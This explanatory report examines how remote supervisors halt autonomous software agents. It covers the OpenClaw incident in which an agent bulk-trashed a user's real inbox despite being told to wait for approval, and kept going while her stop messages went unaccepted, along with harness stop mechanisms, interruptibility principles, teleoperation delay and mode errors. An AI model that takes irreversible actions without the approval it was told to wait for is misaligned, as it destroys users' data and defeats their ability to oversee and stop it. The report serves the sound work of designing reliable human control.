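# Halting Autonomous Software Agents from a Distance

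## What has to happen for a person elsewhere to halt an agent?

A software agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Each change an agent makes outside itself, such as deleting a file, sending an email or making a payment, is called an effect. Because a task can take minutes or hours, people often start an agent and leave, and can then reach it only through a phone, a chat window or a web console. The person who remains responsible for the agent while away is the remote supervisor. To halt the agent, the remote supervisor has to use these channels to stop it from acting and then deal with the effects it has already had.

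### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, a widely seen attempt to halt an agent remotely failed. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini and had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue then pointed it at a real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began moving mail to the trash in bulk.

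The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of the phone screenshot. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the chat filled with the commands the agent was running, one of them annotated "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue stopped the agent by running to the Mac mini and killing its processes there. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that her post about the episode drew close to 10 million views.

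Yue's explanation was compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and the emails it reads. When the text outgrows the window, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that the summary dropped the instruction to wait for approval. The instruction had existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that text in the agent's separate memory file would effectively have survived.

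Much of this remains unverified, because Krebs on Security (2026) and the other outlets relied on Yue's own posts and screenshots. Yue was also unsure of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but thought she might have missed something. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent's reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is only weak evidence against the explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

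The size of the loss is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands of messages vanished. The usual figure, hundreds, matches the agent's own message to Yue, which The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces. That count includes emails the agent only archived.

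### The agent loop

Yue was trying to interrupt a loop between a model and a harness, the program around it, in this case OpenClaw. The model, usually on a company's servers, receives text and returns text. The harness gathers the instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results, and sends them to the model. If the reply requests a tool, such as a shell command or a web search, the harness executes it. The tool often runs on the host machine, here the Mac mini. To act on an outside service such as a mail provider, it presents credentials, typically a stored token used in place of the user's password. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the conversation back to the model. A run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

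A supervisor can intervene at any of these parts, with different consequences. An in-band stop is a message to the model, and it works only if the model reads the message and follows it. The model reads nothing while a tool is running. By default, OpenClaw currently delivers a message sent during a run after the pending tool calls finish and before the next call to the model. An out-of-band stop bypasses the model. For example, the harness can abandon the run and block further tool calls, regardless of the model's output.

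Neither of these necessarily stops a command that has already started, because the command runs as a separate process on the host and may continue until it finishes or something terminates it. OpenClaw's *FAQ* gives a separate kill instruction for background processes, but the user has to ask the agent to run it, so this stop is in-band again. Shutting down the host machine ends both the harness and its local tools. Withdrawing the credentials leaves the harness and tools running but makes later requests to the mail account fail, and a person can often do it from a phone, in the account's security settings. The outside service can also refuse requests, but once it has accepted one, the work runs on its own computers and stopping the agent does not cancel it.

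### From noticing to repair

A remote halt has eight steps. The supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to intervene, reach a control and send the command. The system has to accept the command, and the running work has to stop. The supervisor then has to confirm that it has stopped and repair the damage. Separating these steps is useful because a product can handle most of them well and still fail, which is roughly what happened to Yue.

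Yue noticed fairly early because the agent's commands were appearing in the chat. This was partly luck, since OpenClaw's current documentation says that most tool messages appear only when the user has turned on a more detailed display for the session. With that display off, Yue might not have noticed until emails were missing from the inbox.

Yue took about a minute to decide. Her first message was a question, which was reasonable because nobody wants to abort a job that is going as planned. But the agent was already deleting when she asked. She lacked mode awareness, which means knowing what state an automated system is in and what it will do next.

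The person has to reach a control, and in this case the chat was already open. OpenClaw had an out-of-band stop there. Sending "/stop", or one of a few single words, aborted the current run. Its web console also had a Stop button. However, a text box gives no hint of such commands, and a person in a hurry writes what they would write to a colleague. Designers call a control that a person can see, reach and use an intervention affordance. The chat command was not visible, though anyone who already knew it could reach and use it.

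Yue's commands went out, but the halt failed at acceptance, and OpenClaw's source code suggests how. Before the developers changed it, the harness converted each message to lower case and checked whether the whole message matched one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The old list is visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that replaced it. "Stop" alone would have matched, but "STOP OPENCLAW" and Yue's other messages did not, so the harness would have treated them as ordinary conversation.

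Ordinary messages could wait a long time to reach the model. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a design document dated 3 January, describes a default under which messages that arrived during a run stayed in a queue until the run ended, when the harness passed them to the model together. If Yue's installation worked that way, the model did not see any of the stop messages while it was deleting mail. Accounts in which the agent "ignored" its orders would then be wrong about the mechanism, because the orders had not reached the model. Yue's version and settings are not public, so this is an inference from the code and the defaults of the time, though it fits the screenshot. Whether models obey the stop messages they do read is a separate question for experiments.

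The developers quickly added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which are Yue's own words, as triggers. An automated test in the same change still required "do not do that" to have no effect, but release 2026.2.24, whose number matches the day after Yue's post, made that phrase a trigger too (OpenClaw, 2026). The whole message still has to match a trigger, so "stop deleting my email" would not count. Such a message is now more likely to reach the model, because OpenClaw began passing messages into an active run by default on 29 April, according to Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026).

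Even the correct command may not halt an agent. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) for early June describes a fix to "/compact", the command a user types to start compaction manually. Before the fix, the harness did not register manual compaction as an active run, so "/stop", the command the manual prescribes, did nothing during compaction.

Yue's case does not show how quickly the agent would have stopped after accepting a stop command, because it apparently accepted none before she reached the Mac mini. The comment about looping raises another possible difficulty. If the agent had put the whole deletion into one looping shell command, a stop that took effect only between tool calls would have come after the mail was gone.

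A halt can be measured by its stop time, which runs from the first unwanted effect to the last, and its overrun, which is the set of effects that occur after the person gives the stop command. Yue's first order is timestamped 6:01 and the last 6:03, so the agent apparently kept working for between one and three minutes, not counting the run to the Mac mini. A second of network delay would hardly have mattered by comparison.

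Yue confirmed the halt by killing the processes at the machine. Someone who can't do that needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a list of running processes or an inbox that has stopped shrinking, because the agent's own assurance is not enough. After the incident, the agent produced an apology and a promise that "It won't happen again", and wrote the approval rule into its memory file. The saved rule may help with later runs, but it doesn't restore any mail. Restoring the mail meant finding hundreds of messages in the trash and the archive and deciding which to put back.

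### What each kind of halt leaves running

People use "stop" for several operations that end different things. The differences matter most to someone who is away and cannot check the machine to see what is still running.

| Kind of halt | What it does | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent and keeps its state so that work can resume | The harness, the credentials, and any command already in progress |
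| Cancel | Asks the current run to end, usually at the next point where the software checks for such a request | The harness, which will take new work; background processes; scheduled jobs |
| Kill | Forces the agent's process or virtual machine to terminate | Jobs on outside services; separate processes the agent started; credentials that still work |
| Revocation | Withdraws the credentials with which the agent acts on another system | The agent itself, its local tools, and its access to every other system |
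| Rollback | Returns files, data or settings to an earlier saved state | Everything, since it halts nothing |

OpenClaw has both a cancel and a kill, with similar names. The chat command "/stop" ends the current run, clears the messages queued behind it and stops any sub-agents the run started. The command "openclaw gateway stop", typed on the host, shuts down the Gateway, the process that connects the agent to its chat channels. All Things How, a site of technical guides, says people commonly confuse the two when a run seems to hang.

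Yue needed to cancel the agent's task but had to kill its processes instead. Killing them would not by itself have revoked the agent's access to the mailbox, so a restarted agent could have resumed the task. Rollback should also wait until after a halt, because an agent that is still running can delete the restored mail again. Revoking the agent's access might have been Yue's best option from the phone. Revocation requires no cooperation from the harness and no access to the Mac mini, but Yue would have had to find the mail provider's setting while messages were disappearing.

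### Interruptibility as a principle

In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and government institutes to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting consensus report, whose more than 100 contributors include Yue, makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing agents. An agent is interruptible if its human operators can, safely and at any point, pause it, redirect it (correct its course without ending the job), stop it or reverse its actions, and if it cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

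Under the report's division of work, developers should build the shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as system privileges. They should also provide a graduated set of responses, from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally terminating it. Deployers, who put the agent to use, decide how serious an anomaly has to be before each response applies. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for undoing its effects. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

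This division suits a company that buys an agent from a vendor and runs it on a cloud platform, but it suits a private user of OpenClaw less well. Yue was the deployer and also owned the computer, so she was responsible for both the thresholds and the repair. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warned in a 2026 case study that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users should be ready to set up their own guardrails. The same study recommends running kill switches on a control layer that the agent cannot alter. A setup that gives the agent unrestricted shell access to the machine running its harness does not obviously meet that condition.

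"At any point" is also a hard requirement to meet. No control can reverse an email that someone has already read, and a harness that checks for a stop only between tool calls can't be interrupted during a long one. The definition also doesn't specify where the operator is. Yue stopped OpenClaw from the Mac mini's keyboard, but stopping it from the phone required knowing the right word.

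## How much does delay matter to someone in control from a distance?

Anyone who controls a machine from a distance sees its state late, and the machine receives each command late. Engineers began to study these delays in the early 1960s, when spaceflight raised the prospect of operating machinery on the Moon from Earth. Most of their measurements, and most of the later ones on remote driving, concern steering, in which a person guides a machine continuously. A delay of a few tenths of a second can spoil steering but matters much less when the command is to halt, and the early experiments help explain why.

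### Moving and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how delay affects a person using a remote manipulator, a mechanical hand that copies the operator's movements. Operators had to grasp a small block with the hand, which could move in two directions and open or close. The hand responded after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

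With a delay, an operator who keeps moving until the remote hand appears to be in the right place will overshoot, because the hand still has to carry out the movements made during the delay. Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators worked out for themselves how to avoid this. They made one movement, stopped, waited until they could see its result, and only then made the next. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". Each movement is open-loop, meaning the operator gets no feedback until it is over.

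The strategy made the work slow but also predictable. In simplified form, the completion time is

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of times the operator waits, d is the round-trip delay and r is a short reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. An engineer can obtain both T₀ and N by watching people do the task without any delay, and can then calculate how long it will take at any distance.

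Suppose a task takes 6 seconds without delay and needs 14 waits. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, each wait lasts 3.7 seconds, and the task takes 6 + 14 × 3.7 = 57.8 seconds. Reducing the delay to one second cuts the total to 22.8 seconds. Halving the number of waits instead cuts it to 31.9 seconds.

Ferrell's manipulator was very simple, so McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, and others at MIT tested the idea in other settings. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) was the closest check, and used a mechanical arm that could move and rotate in every direction. Black delayed the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape from one recorder to another about two feet away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg,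 in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three moved and then waited, though nobody had suggested it. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, and the average completion time rose linearly with the number of waits.

Even small differences fitted this pattern. Carrying the peg towards a tight hole took an average of 1.9 seconds longer than carrying it towards a loose one, and Black pointed out that one extra wait in every other trial would account for this. The delay also affected precise work the most. Moving an object into its final position needed many small corrections, each followed by a wait, so this step took up a larger share of the total time than it did without delay.

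Moving and waiting works only if nothing else changes during the wait. Black's students had trouble keeping the arm still because their hands drifted on the controls, and even breathing could move the arm. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm in place until the picture caught up.

*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a later experiment in which volunteers guided the tip of a robot arm through a course of small gates. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, they began to alternate between moving and pausing, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. The experimenters then removed the freedom to wait by setting a pace that would finish the course in 90 seconds. At that pace, accuracy tended to fall substantially when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, and some people did not finish in time.

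### Supervisory control

Designers can do little about the delay d on a link to the Moon. Black gives the round trip through a relay satellite as five to six seconds. But they can reduce N, the number of times the person has to wait, by letting each command cover more work. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote site that could make limited decisions while a person supervised it from Earth. A single order to pick up a block could then replace a dozen commands for small movements and the waits between them.

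This arrangement became known as supervisory control. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, Sheridan describes how the person gives the remote machine goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and the machine carries out the task using its own sensors. It reports back what it has accomplished and where it has run into difficulty. Sheridan adds that supervisory control is useful even when the link has no delay, because a machine that is about to collide with something or drop what it is holding has to react faster than a distant person can.

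McCandlish tested supervisory control on a simulated manipulator shown on a computer screen. The operator could steer a pair of fingers directly or call one of three automatic routines, for grasping and lifting a block, searching for its hole, and lowering and releasing it. The routines reduced the strain of watching the task closely more than they reduced the time it took, and operators needed more training to use them. Operators also seemed to want to see what a routine was doing, just to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended.

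In the simulation, the operator's steering had no effect while a routine was running, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time and take over. The switch was an out-of-band stop because it did not need the routine's cooperation.

Giving a software agent a job and leaving is an extreme form of supervisory control. The person states the goal once, and the model and the harness then take perhaps hundreds of actions without further instruction. Network delay hardly slows the job, since the agent rarely waits for the person. However, the agent keeps acting while the person waits for news of it, unlike Ferrell's mechanical hand, which stood still during the wait.

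Summer Yue instructed OpenClaw to propose deletions and not act until told, which would have restored moving and waiting. If an agent has 300 emails to delete and the person takes 30 seconds to answer each request, the formula gives two and a half hours of waiting. Proposing the emails in six batches of 50 would reduce the wait to three minutes, if each answer still takes 30 seconds. Larger batches reduce the waiting but let the agent do more between approvals.

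### Delay in remote driving

Remote driving has the most detailed figures on delay, because the driver of a moving car cannot wait between corrections. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review by Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, gives limits taken from an earlier paper by Zhang. A constant delay below 170 milliseconds has little effect, and drivers can adapt to delays of up to 300 milliseconds. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, they have serious difficulty handling the vehicle, even at low speed. Above 700 milliseconds, they can hardly ever respond in time. These limits apply to constant delays, and the review treats long delays that vary as a harder problem.

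An experiment with human operators found a decline in about the same range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, delaying their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Drivers became slower and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. For both speed and accuracy, the first statistically significant drop from one step to the next came between 200 and 300 milliseconds, though an experiment with only ten people could easily have missed a smaller decline at shorter delays. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower speed as a deliberate choice by the drivers to keep control. This resembles moving and waiting, adapted to a vehicle that has to keep going.

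Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, found a much sharper failure, but they tested an automatic lane-keeping controller, not human drivers. The controller searched for the lane in a delayed camera picture and sent steering commands back to a simulated car with a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour. The car completed all of its runs with no delay added to the picture, 93% with 75 milliseconds added, half with 150 and 37% with 225.

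Khalil and Kwon report that control collapses at a delay between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Their results fit that range best if it refers to the total delay, since the video took about 62 milliseconds to arrive even with no added delay. The share of runs completed fell from 93% at a measured total delay of about 136 milliseconds to 50% at about 211. The controller was correcting for a position the car had already left, so it steered too far one way, then too far back, and many runs ended in a collision. When Khalil and Kwon combined the longest video delay with a 100-millisecond delay in the steering commands, only 10% of runs succeeded. A person might do better than this controller by slowing down, or worse because human reactions add further delay.

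The network is often the smaller part of the delay, even in driving. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) remotely drove a real car over a commercial 5G mobile network. Sending a command to the car and getting a reply took 47 milliseconds on average. Video took 202 milliseconds to get from the camera to the driver's screen, a measurement accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. Much of the difference probably comes from capturing, compressing and displaying the video. The steering could also lag behind a command by as much as 750 milliseconds. Most of the driver's lag would therefore have remained even if the network had no delay. Testouri and colleagues considered the system safe only below 20 kilometres an hour.

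### Why a halt tolerates more delay

Steering is sensitive to delay because each correction depends on the result of the one before, so the operator has to wait out the delay every time. A steering command can also be wrong by the time it arrives, since the angle that would have kept a car in its lane a moment ago may now take it off the road. But a person sends a stop command only once, and it's still the right command when it arrives. Someone with a two-second delay could not safely drive a car in traffic but could halt an agent nearly as well as someone with a fast connection.

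The limits from remote driving therefore shouldn't serve as requirements for a stop button. They do matter when halting involves steering. For example, a person may use remote desktop software, which shows the host computer's screen on the phone, to move the pointer to a small button and click it. Moving the pointer needs continuous feedback, so with a long delay the person will have to move it a little and wait, as Ferrell's operators did.

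Delay also adds up when a halt takes several exchanges. To revoke an agent's access to a mailbox, a person may have to open the account settings, find the list of connected applications, select the agent and confirm the choice. If this takes six pages and each takes two seconds to load, the person waits 12 seconds, in addition to the time spent reading. A single stop command on the same connection would arrive within two seconds. Removing pages would help this person more than a slightly faster network.

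Delay during a halt lets an action have additional effects before it stops. An operator who pours a liquid with a delayed manipulator sees the cup fill up late, and the hand goes on pouring until the command to stop reaches it. The amount spilled is the rate of flow multiplied by the delay. Similarly, an agent that is deleting emails goes on deleting them until the command to stop reaches it, but a person away from the computer may take minutes to check on it.

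### Counting the unwanted effects

Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) divide the lag in remote driving into network delay, processing delay, the human operator's reaction time and the time the vehicle takes to act. A similar division works for an agent. If the agent produces unwanted effects at a steady rate, their number is

unwanted effects = rate × (noticing + deciding + reaching the control + network delay + wait for the next check) + operations already dispatched

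Noticing starts with the first unwanted effect. The wait for the next check runs from the command's arrival until the harness looks for it and stops issuing new work. The last term covers requests that an outside service has already accepted. Effects that occur before the harness checks belong in the first term, so the formula doesn't count them twice.

In a hypothetical case, an agent is deleting three emails a second while its owner is out. The owner notices after 60 seconds, takes 20 seconds to decide that something is wrong, and takes another 10 to open the app and press stop. The command arrives 0.2 seconds later, a cautious figure for a phone, since Kamtam and colleagues report about 0.11 seconds for vehicle commands over 4G. The harness checks for a stop only between tool calls, each of which spends 30 seconds deleting a batch of emails, so a command that arrives at a random moment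 waits 15 seconds on average. By then the mail provider has also accepted 12 more deletions that it has not yet carried out.

The delays add up to 105.2 seconds. At three emails a second, the agent deletes about 316 emails in that time, and the 12 deletions already dispatched bring the total to 328. The table shows the result of changing one part of the system at a time, then two together.

| Change | Sum of the delays | Emails deleted |
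|---|---|---|
| No change | 105.2 seconds | 328 |
| Network ten times faster | 105.0 seconds | 327 |
| A check for a stop every second | 90.7 seconds | 284 |
| Owner notices after 10 seconds | 55.2 seconds | 178 |
| Owner notices after 10 seconds, and a check every second | 40.7 seconds | 134 |
| Agent limited to 1.5 deletions a second | 105.2 seconds | 170 |

Making the network ten times faster saves about half an email. More frequent checks save 44 emails, and faster noticing saves 150. Experiments would have to measure how quickly people who are away notice a problem, but the true time would have to be far shorter than the 60 seconds assumed here for the network to become important. Slowing the agent down also works well because it reduces the damage done during every delay, but the job then takes twice as long when nothing is wrong.

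The order changes if the aim is to reduce the overrun, which in this example is 58 emails. That includes 46 that the agent deletes after the owner presses stop, while the command travels and waits for a check, and the 12 already dispatched. Noticing sooner does not reduce the overrun, but checking every second reduces it to 14. A vendor that advertises a small overrun may therefore have a very good stop mechanism, and its customers may still lose hundreds of emails, because most of the deletions happened before anyone pressed the button.

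The wait for the next check can also be much longer than the average call length suggests. Suppose an agent repeatedly makes nine tool calls of one second each and then one of 60 seconds. A stop command that arrives at a random moment will probably arrive during the long call, which takes up 60 of every 69 seconds, so the average wait is about 26 seconds. An estimate based on half the average call length of 6.9 seconds would be only about 3.5 seconds. To shorten the wait, a developer has to break up the longest calls or make them interruptible, because speeding up the short ones achieves almost nothing.

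The network delay matters more when a program detects the problem. Suppose an automatic monitor detects the unwanted deletions in 0.1 seconds and sends the stop command, and the harness checks for that command before each deletion. The network's 0.2 seconds is then over 40% of the total delay, but the total is less than half a second, long enough for only one or two deletions. Making the agent much faster doesn't change each delay's share of the deletions. If the agent in the original example deleted 3,000 records a second, it would delete 600 during the network delay and 315,000 during the other delays.

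All of these figures assume that the stop command arrives. A phone without a signal can add minutes or hours of delay, which a faster connection elsewhere would not reduce. The calculation also treats all effects as equal. That is reasonable for emails moved to a trash folder but not for payments, because the first payment could empty the account and a faster stop would not prevent that.

The steady rate is another simplification. An agent can delete emails one at a time, or it can send the mail provider a single request to delete a thousand. In the second case, almost all the damage comes from the last term of the formula, the operations already dispatched. If the provider can't cancel the request, neither faster noticing nor more frequent checks will save any of the thousand emails once the agent has sent it. Limiting how many emails a single request can delete would reduce the loss.

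## How can a remote supervisor tell what the agent is doing and what a command will do?

A stop command can arrive promptly and still fail because the system is in a state where the command does something else. Engineers call such a state a mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. Typing a password with Caps Lock on is a common example. The error occurs only when a person has lost track of the mode and the machine responds to the same action differently in different modes.

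Avoiding such errors requires mode awareness. Sarter and Woods stress that this includes anticipating what the system will do, because an advanced system can change modes without being told to.

### Pilots and flight management systems

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that flies the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. It has at least five modes for changing altitude, each with its own rules. Short labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active.

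The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking about times the system had surprised them. The 135 pilots who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Most of these involved a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate pushes the airspeed outside its target range, the system switches to another mode, and the aircraft may suddenly climb or descend at a very different rate. Another 54 reports described trouble entering data, largely because the airline was using three versions of the software that required different formats. The reports show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often, because most pilots didn't reply.

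Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training and tested 20 pilots individually in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes, and the other six were finishing their training. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the experimenters introduced events and asked questions. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but many did not know how to stop something the automation was doing.

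One question was how the pilots would abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the throttles to takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Their procedure would have worked above 64 knots, where the pilot can override the autothrottle by hand. The pilots were only describing what they would do, and two suggested holding the throttles back, so some might have coped in a real takeoff.

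The experimenters also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn. Only three could name all three methods that worked, and 14 suggested at least one that did not. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

In another test, the experimenters cut the simulated radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols disappeared from the display, but some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault.

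Seven pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, at least once without activating a mode that would act on it. The researchers compared this to talking to a human colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to fly there. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw relied on a similar assumption, that a plainly worded order would be enough.

Sarter and Woods connect such misunderstandings to the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. In their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting it then also activated a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits already programmed. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

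Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that flight crews usually discovered their misunderstandings of the automation from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays. A remote supervisor is worse off because the display may be the only way to observe the agent's behavior.

### The Nogales crash

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot accidentally shut off its fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) traces the error to a change of control between two consoles.

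The two consoles were almost identical. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Each had a condition lever with three positions. On the console in control of the aircraft, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine, the middle position cut it off, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the same lever opened, locked or closed the camera's iris. That lever was usually in the middle position.

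The pilot had resumed control at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards one of the screens went blank and came back with frozen data, and he decided to move to the camera console. A checklist required him to match its levers to those on the first console before transferring control, and a technician should have taken the second seat to help. He did not match the levers or get a technician to help. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces part of the NTSB's factual report, says he described himself as in a "hurry". When control moved to the camera console, the lever there that had been locking the camera's iris cut off the fuel.

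The pilot saw the aircraft losing altitude but did not know why. The camera console's main display was not showing engine data, which a camera operator does not normally need. A lower display normally showed engine faults, but it mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. An alarm also sounded, but the tone was the same for every fault, and the technician thought it meant they had lost a satellite connection.

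The pilot also found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen. It was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Instead, he switched off the ground station's data terminal to break the radio link and start the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned. The aircraft entered the procedure but could not climb without an engine. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power. It glided below the ground station's line of sight, and the station never regained contact. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

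Other pilots did not understand the lost-link mode well either. The NTSB found that they did not know which way the aircraft would fly at first, or what could happen if the altitude setting was wrong. One pilot had entered an altitude at takeoff and had not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of its approved airspace. Commanding a machine to enter a mode is risky when the supervisor can't predict what it will do in that mode.

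The NTSB gave the probable cause as the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. Using the checklist would have prevented the crash, but the design made the mistake easy. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator model that had no condition lever and only 27 on this one. In 2004 the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft also stopped after a change of operating positions, though that crew restarted it. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before takeoff on the day of the accident, so a hurried transfer was foreseeable.

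After the crash, an interlock was proposed that would block the transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, so the pilot would not have to remember to match them. The NTSB could not judge whether the change worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. Such an interlock would also need to show which lever was wrong, since a pilot with a frozen console has little time to search.

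### What a busy agent does with new input

Like the lever at Nogales, a message typed into an agent's text box can have different effects depending on the product, its settings and what the agent is doing. The harness may queue the message until the current work ends, pass it to the model as guidance during that work (many products call this steering), or treat it as an interrupt and end the work.

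The table shows what should happen when a person types "Stop deleting those files" while an agent is working. Its sources are OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (for the coding agent Claude Code), Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, and GitHub's guide to its command-line agent, Copilot CLI. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

| Product and setting | What happens to the message |
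|---|---|
| OpenClaw, "steer" (the default) | The model normally receives it as guidance after the tools now running finish |
| OpenClaw, "followup" or "collect" | It waits until the run ends |
| OpenClaw, "interrupt" | The harness ends the run, then starts a new one with the message |
| Claude Code, sent with Enter | It waits for the current tool calls to finish, then reaches the model in the same turn |
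| Replit, "Steer" (the default) | The agent receives it as guidance during the turn |
| Replit, "Queue" | It waits until the turn ends |
| Copilot CLI | The agent receives it as guidance on the current task |

Only one of these settings makes the sentence an interrupt. In OpenClaw, the setting can also differ between chat channels. The sample configuration in its manual uses "steer" in general but "collect" for the chat service Discord. With that configuration, if someone switched from the web console to Discord, their messages would wait until the end of a run instead of reaching the model during it.

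Even with one setting, the effect of a message depends on the work in progress. If an OpenClaw agent has requested ten deletions in sequence, a message that arrives during the third makes the harness skip the remaining seven. If the agent has requested all ten in parallel, OpenClaw lets them all finish before the model sees the message. A person watching from a phone could not predict the effect without knowing whether the deletions were running in sequence or in parallel.

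The same keyboard shortcut can also do different things. In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter sends any queued messages immediately. If the agent is only writing a response, this usually interrupts the turn. But if the agent is running a shell command that can move to the background, the command keeps running there while the model reads the messages. Before version 2.1.281, the shortcut interrupted the turn in both cases, according to Anthropic. Someone who learned it as a way to interrupt could now press it and leave a deletion running. In some terminals, Ctrl+Enter registers as plain Enter and only adds the message to the queue. In Replit, Ctrl+Enter either queues or steers, whichever the user has not set as their preference.

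Claude Code's Esc key interrupts the current turn and then sends whatever the person had queued. Suppose someone has queued "Now do the same in the archive folder" and then sees that the agent is deleting the wrong files. Pressing Esc would end the turn and immediately give the agent the instruction about the archive. To prevent this, the person would have to take back the queued message first.

The manuals do not report how often people make these mistakes. *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes one example. The user who wrote it expected the "Steer" function of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to insert an instruction into the current response. In tests, the agent finished the response before acting on the new message. The user came to find this useful for planning work in stages, but it would not help someone trying to prevent a deletion.

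The first remedy Sarter and Woods suggest for mode errors is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. One way to apply this to agents is to give the interrupt its own control, as Replit does with its Stop button, and keep the text box for conversation. The control should do the same thing in every mode. This is safer than treating every message that contains "stop" as an interrupt, because "stop using tabs in these files" is an ordinary correction, and ending the run would waste work.

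### Approvals, locations and devices

An agent's approval mode determines which actions it may take without asking, but changing the mode may not affect work in progress. OpenClaw, for example, keeps the permissions configured at the start of a run until the run ends, although it continues to check whether the requester's access is still valid. Someone who tightens the permissions from a phone during a run could therefore wrongly expect the next deletion to require approval.

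Claude Code's other settings also differ in when changes take effect. A model change applies from the next request in the current turn, but a change to fast mode applies only from the next turn. Airliner displays distinguish active modes from armed ones, which are ready to take over later. An agent's display could do the same, for example by showing "Deletes without asking. Approval required from next run."

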